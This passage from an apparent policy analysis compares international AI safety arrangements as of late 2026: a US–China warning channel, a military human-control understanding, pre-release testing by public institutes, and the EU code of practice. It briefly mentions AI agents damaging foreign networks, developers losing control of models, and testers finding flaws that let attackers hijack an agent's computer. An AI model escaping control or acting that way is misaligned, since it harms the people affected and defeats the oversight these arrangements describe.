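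On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could mean comparing methods without either side testing the other's models. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

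It is unclear whether the channel works yet. In November, Bessent still spoke of it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. By early December there was no public sign that either government had used it, though they could be using it in secret. The governments could show that it works without revealing anything sensitive by announcing regular test messages. Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which dates from 1963, send each other a test message every hour.

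A working line is also of little use if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. The agreement should therefore name an office that must reply within a fixed time, even when relations are bad.

Both countries could gain from such a channel without trusting each other much. Suppose an AI agent from one country damages the other's networks, and the victim thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the damage was deliberate. From experience, it expects a government to send a warning after 90 percent of accidents but only 30 percent of deliberate attacks. The victim should then lower its estimate to 33 percent if a warning arrives and raise it to 91 percent if none does. The government responsible for an accident therefore has a strong reason to send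 a warning.

This works only if false warnings are rarer than honest ones. If attackers sent warnings as often as honest senders did, the victim's estimate would stay at 60 percent whether or not it received one. A useful warning should include details that an attacker would not want to reveal, such as which system lost control and how the victim can block it.

The channel leaves detection largely to the country that has something to hide. If a developer loses control of a model inside its own data centre, its government can stay silent, and the other side may never know. Neither side has announced a penalty for silence or a procedure for leaving the agreement, so a government could abandon the channel by ceasing to reply.

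#### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only a more general appeal by Xi to keep AI under human control. Both accounts appear in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the understanding.

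By Bessent's account, the agreement could be deep. Armed forces want AI partly because it is fast, and waiting for a human decision slows them down. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. He agreed that clear limits are necessary, because commanders under pressure could otherwise come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

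But neither government has published such limits. An officer who approves a list of targets in ten seconds is "involved" in the decision, and each country can choose for itself which actions count as "major". Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Inspectors would also find compliance very hard to check, because a software change can make a weapon that waits for a human order one day act alone the next.

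The understanding is therefore best treated as a starting point for negotiation. Chinese negotiators could reasonably say they never accepted Bessent's wording. The two leaders may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and a joint text with even one defined term would be progress. A deeper agreement looks unlikely for now, because Trump declared at the Shenzhen summit that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

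### Testing before release

Agreements between developers and public institutes are older than the Accord and more practical. Anthropic and OpenAI first agreed in August 2024 to give the American institute, now called CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined them by May 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute has its own arrangements with leading developers.

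These arrangements now rest more on cooperation than on law. KSL reports that the Trump administration cancelled earlier requirements that developers share safety test results with the government. On 2 June 2026 the president signed an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) describes its aims as working with companies to protect computer systems from attack, preventing theft of American technology and developing the country's AI capabilities. According to Crowell & Moring, the president ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before public release. By September, the White House had not published its framework for this system.

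Developers can benefit from giving states access to their systems. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker who combined them with another technique could, in about 50 percent of attempts, take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Without CAISI, it might have found them later, possibly after criminals did.

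The number of tests is weaker evidence of depth than how often the findings led a developer to change a safeguard or delay a release. CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations could include many that changed nothing. An institute could instead report how often its findings led to such changes or delays without describing the flaws, so the developer could hardly object that the figure helped attackers.

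An institute usually finds out that it did not receive a model when the developer releases it, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. But an institute cannot ask to test an internal model it has never heard of.

A developer that withdraws from testing breaks no public law and pays no fixed penalty, but in the United States it takes a political risk. The export order against Anthropic that June showed officials could cut off access to a model even though testing was voluntary. A developer may keep cooperating because it prefers technical discussions with CAISI to a sudden order from another part of the government.

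Britain has less of this kind of power over American companies, although its institute is better at testing. Sanger calls the American institute "a bit player" in current debates and describes the British one as far larger and more powerful. Its expertise makes it useful to developers but cannot replace permission from the US government.

The institutes also work together. In November 2024, Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have run joint exercises to find out why different testers get different results from the same model, including when the model acts as an agent.

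The network gives its members no right to test a company's unreleased models. Kenya, for example, can help improve a test of cyberattack skills, but it must persuade the developer or the American government to let it run that test on a new model. This limit makes the network easy to keep together, because each institute gains from better methods and gives up little. The members could cooperate more closely by promising to share a short summary of any finding that affects another member's safety, if developers had agreed to this in their testing contracts.

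### The EU code of practice

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, after outside experts drafted it in consultation with companies and civil society. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to providers of general-purpose models broadly. The chapter on safety and security applies only to the most advanced models, which the EU's AI Act describes as carrying "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk if a developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train the model.

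A developer that follows the code's safety chapter must write a framework for managing severe risks and assess each model against it. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. The developer then sends a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office. It must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

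The code's deadlines for reporting incidents are much firmer than anything in the Accord. A developer must send a first report within two days of learning that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A similar rule in Australia would have shortened OpenAI's delay over the Medicare breach. However, reports under the code go to the EU, which would still have to decide whether to warn another country.

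#### Who signed

In August 2025 the Commission's first list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No Chinese developer was on the list.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI supported the safety part but thought the copyright rules went too far. Google signed the whole code but warned that parts of it could slow product releases in Europe or expose trade secrets. A company can therefore accept an agreement that it expects to harm its business if it expects refusing to do more harm.

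#### What signing changes

A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the AI Act, and the Commission has said it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the code. A company that has not signed must explain how it complies by other means and can expect more requests for information. The Commission may also consider a company's commitments under the code when setting a fine.

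Suppose following the code costs a developer 10 a year, proving compliance another way costs 12, and leaving the European market costs 50. The developer signs, even though it would prefer to have no duties at all. If the other method costs only 8, the developer does not sign, but it still has to do what the law requires. Leaving the code is therefore much less tempting than leaving a voluntary pause, because the developer's legal duty remains.

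This is a strong design, but it depends on a capable regulator. The AI Office has to read long technical reports and notice what a developer has left out. Its enforcement powers are only a few months old, so there is little evidence of how it will use them against a large company. The US government could also press the EU to relax its demands on American developers. If companies came to expect weak enforcement, they could remain signatories but give the AI Office less useful reports.

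The code doesn't require signatories to help one another. If one company delays a model because an evaluator found a serious risk, the others can keep selling theirs. But every signatory owes the same kind of assessment to the same authority, so a careful company has somewhat less reason to fear that its rivals will skip it.

### How the four agreements compare

Meta signed the Accord but refused the EU code, and xAI signed all of the Accord but only the safety chapter of the code. These choices are consistent with the Accord requiring less than the code. They do not prove that safety duties were the obstacle, because xAI accepted the code's safety duties and Meta's objections were mainly legal.

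Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument also fits the comparison, since the code has both the strongest penalties and the most detailed promises. But the penalties are one reason companies joined the code, so its long list of signatories is poor evidence that the same companies would accept equally deep promises without a law behind them.

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Question | The Accord | US–China dialogue and channel | Testing by public institutes | EU code of practice |
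|---|---|---|---|---|
| How deep is it? | Shallow for companies that already have evaluators, perhaps deeper for others | Shallow so far, with no limit on development | Moderate, with early access but no power to block a release | The deepest, with outside evaluation and deadlines for reports |
| What does a member gain by staying? | Official goodwill and public trust | A lower risk that the other side mistakes an accident for an attack | Expert help in finding flaws, and official goodwill | A recognised way to comply with the law |
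| What support does it owe? | None | A warning after a serious incident | None to other developers | None to other signatories |
| What would a breach cost? | Reputation, and possibly a deception case | The other government's trust | Reputation, and a risk of harsher measures in the United States | Fines or limits on sales if the company also breaks the AI Act |
| Who could detect a breach? | The company's auditor and board | The other government, if it learns of the incident | The institute, except for models it has never heard of | The AI Office, which can demand documents and access |
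| What response does it provide for? | None | None announced | No public penalty | Investigation and penalties under the AI Act |
| How can a member leave? | By announcement, or by doing less | By ceasing to reply | By withholding the next model | It can leave the code, but the AI Act still applies |
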